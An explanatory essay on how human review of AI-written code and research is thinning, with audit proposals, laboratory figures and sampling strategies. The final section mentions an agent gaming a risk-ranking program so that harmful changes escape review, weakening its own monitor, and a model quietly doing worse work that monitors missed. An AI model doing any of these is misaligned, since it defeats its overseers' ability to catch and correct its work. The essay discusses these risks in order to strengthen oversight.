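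A person other than the author formally reviewed consistently about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. Human review was much rarer for 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had at least 300 pull requests merged in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024. By 2026, the share was below 30%, or around 40% counting only projects that were active throughout.

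Comments fell much more than coverage. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers made per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on code with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other code.

The first of those figures is about what we would expect if reviewers made as many comments on each contributor's code as before. A contributor who submits 183% more code submits 2.83 times as much, so each line would get 1/2.83, or 35%, as many comments. Reviewers may therefore be giving each contributor the same amount of attention, spread over nearly three times as much code.

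Comments are a poor measure of attention, though. A reviewer can read every line carefully and have nothing to add, or correct the spelling in code she hasn't understood. An AI reviewer may have already dealt with the obvious problems, and routine code needs little discussion. Only 20–26% of ordinary pull requests had any line-by-line comments. The researchers also counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, which may exaggerate the fall if pull requests have grown. They treat the measure as a reason to investigate and warn against drawing conclusions about understanding from a change in it.

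The commercial firms moved in the opposite direction. Their average pull request grew by only about 6% in size (44% more lines in 35.7% more requests), while comments per change rose by 38.6%, which implies roughly 30% more comments per line. Firms can move paid staff from coding to review, which may be harder for an open project. The two studies also measure different things, since Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of adopting agents, while the open-source figures reflect everything that changed over two years.

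### Testing whether anyone understands the work

*Comprehension Audits* proposes measuring understanding directly by questioning the people responsible. Independent auditors would work inside an AI laboratory for months and choose contributions to examine. A contribution might be a completed experiment, a change to the training method or a new dataset, regardless of how many agents worked on it.

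The auditors first study the code, results and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed during development. The team may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions. For each important aspect of the contribution, at least one person must be able to answer well and must have understood it when the team approved the work.

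A team can pass, pass conditionally, or fail. If it fails, the laboratory cannot release any system that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the gaps in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit would be suspended from releasing anything.

The laboratory would not have to audit everything. If a share *p* of all contributions would fail and the auditors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

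1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 25% and 17 audits, all 17 would pass only 0.75^17, or 0.8%, of the time, so the auditors would find a failure with a probability of over 99%. The number of audits needed rises quickly as failures become rarer:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
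| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

The paper suggests a modest budget of 17 audits a quarter. If two auditors spent a week preparing each one, the programme would need about three full-time auditors, which a large laboratory could easily afford.

The formula assumes that auditors always recognise poor understanding. If they did so only 70% of the time, 17 audits would still have a 96% chance of finding a failure, so the method works even with imperfect auditors. But it is reliable only for widespread problems. If one contribution in a thousand contains a hidden danger, 17 random audits have less than a 2% chance of including it.

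The proposal requires teams to have a deep understanding only of a system's design, its code and the process that produced it. They would need less depth on findings, and would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does. These limits are a response to the objection that every team would fail because nobody fully understands how modern AI models work. They make the test passable, but they also exempt the part of AI research where a misunderstanding could matter most.

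Auditors may also go easy on a laboratory that pays them or controls their access, and laboratories may weaken the rules to keep up with competitors. The paper concedes that the strongest protection against competitive pressure would be a legal requirement for all of them. It tries to prevent scapegoating by making the result a finding about the team, with no effect on anyone's performance review. (A team that has just blocked a release may not find this entirely convincing.)

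No laboratory has tried such an audit, so nobody knows whether auditors would agree on grades. Passing would not mean that the work is correct, because a team can explain its design fluently and still have missed a planted flaw. But the prospect of an audit may lead staff to check more, as accountability seemed to do for the pilots and students.

### What the laboratories report

Leading laboratories publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but none on how well their staff understand that work. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention at least once. OpenAI followed it in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting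 two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

Anthropic said that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work, and led or collaborated on over 90%. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the result. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

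Nobody can rank the laboratories by these numbers, because OpenAI counts tasks, Anthropic measures shares of work and Google DeepMind counts code changes. An intervention is also ambiguous, because a researcher might have read the code and found a subtle error, or might have seen a program crash and told the agent to try again. *Comprehension Audits* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said at what level of these measures it would limit automation.

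OpenAI's September report leaves people to set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, but it does not commit them to reading the work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at the company, wrote that colleagues were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," he added. Another researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had little choice but to have a second copy of the model read the first copy's output.

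Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and places Anthropic on its third step, where automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions. He says the company is pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents and hundreds or thousands run at once. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The start-up Recursive is pursuing AI research that improves itself with automated review, but acknowledges that making this safe is an unsolved problem.

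*Comprehension Audits* argues that review should stay human because nobody has shown AI review to be adequate. Human review would struggle to meet the same standard, because people missed nearly half of the web agent's wrong answers when judging them was their only task. A laboratory could compare human and AI reviewers by planting errors in real work and counting how many each finds. Even if the AI reviewer found more, there would be a reason to keep some human review, because a copy of the model that wrote the code may share that model's blind spots or aims.

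### A conference that asks authors to explain

Academic reviewers, like programmers, have a fast-growing amount of AI-assisted work to check. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. In a post explaining them, its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the rules, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

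In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in recent editions. At three reviews per paper, the committee would need about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. The cap on submissions applies to each author, so the total can still grow if more authors submit.

The video makes authors do part of the work of checking. A model may now produce a paper in an afternoon, but a person still has to learn the argument well enough to present it in public. This takes less expert time than a full comprehension audit, but it is a weaker test, because authors can rehearse a script that AI wrote and viewers can't interrupt with questions. A ten-minute conversation with an expert would reveal more, but 1,665 of those would take nearly 280 hours of experts' time. Formal proofs can save reviewers much of the work of checking correctness, though the committee still has to decide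 which results are worth presenting.

### What waiting for people costs

Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years to estimate how much slow review limits software output. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, which is 2.8 times as much software as in the first case. Five-year simulations of AI are very uncertain, but a company would find even a much smaller gap hard to ignore if its competitors had stopped waiting for review.

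Woodruff worries that managers will close the gap by making review look faster, for example by approving more changes automatically or setting targets for how quickly staff must approve code. On a chart of approval times, this looks the same as real improvement, such as smaller changes and better tests, and the difference may not appear for months.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how often it prevents damage. Suppose a review costs $200 in time and delay, one change in a hundred has a serious error, and the reviewer catches half of these errors. Reviewing every change then pays if a serious error costs more than $40,000 on average. If better agents reduce serious errors to one change in ten thousand, reviewing every change pays only if the average serious error costs more than $4 million. A cost-conscious company will therefore review fewer changes as its agents improve. If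 other people bear the damage, it will review fewer than is best for society, which is an argument for applying the same rules to all competitors.

Delay may waste fewer resources than it appears to, because people and machines can do other work in the meantime. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. The following week, the computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2%, but work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. The restriction was a security measure, not a wait for reviewers, but it suggests that holding up one project needn't leave expensive hardware idle, although that project is still delayed.

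### Checking by sample, by risk or by exception

Since people can't read everything, a company has to choose what they read. Suppose its agents make 10,000 changes a month, 20 of which have a serious hidden flaw, and its reviewers have time to read 500. If they pick at random, they will read an average of one flawed change a month, and they may not notice the flaw.

If a program first ranks the changes by risk, and 16 of the flawed ones are in the top 500, reviewers who read those 500 and catch half of the flaws will find eight. This is far better, but nobody reads the four flawed changes ranked below the top 500. Anyone who knows how the ranking works, including an agent with access to its code, could try to write a harmful change that ranks that low.

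Checking a small random sample of the supposedly safe changes is therefore also worthwhile. A sample of fifty would almost certainly miss those four. But if the ranking had gone badly wrong and 5% of the "safe" changes were flawed, the sample would include at least one flawed change 92% of the time.

Checking by exception takes the least human time, because people look only when an alarm goes off. It is probably good enough for work that is easy to test and undo, such as the layout of an internal web page. It is much riskier for research on AI safety, where OpenAI's monitors mostly missed a model that was doing worse work without saying so. People also need to read every change to the monitoring program itself, however long the queue, because if an agent weakens that program, no alarm will go off.
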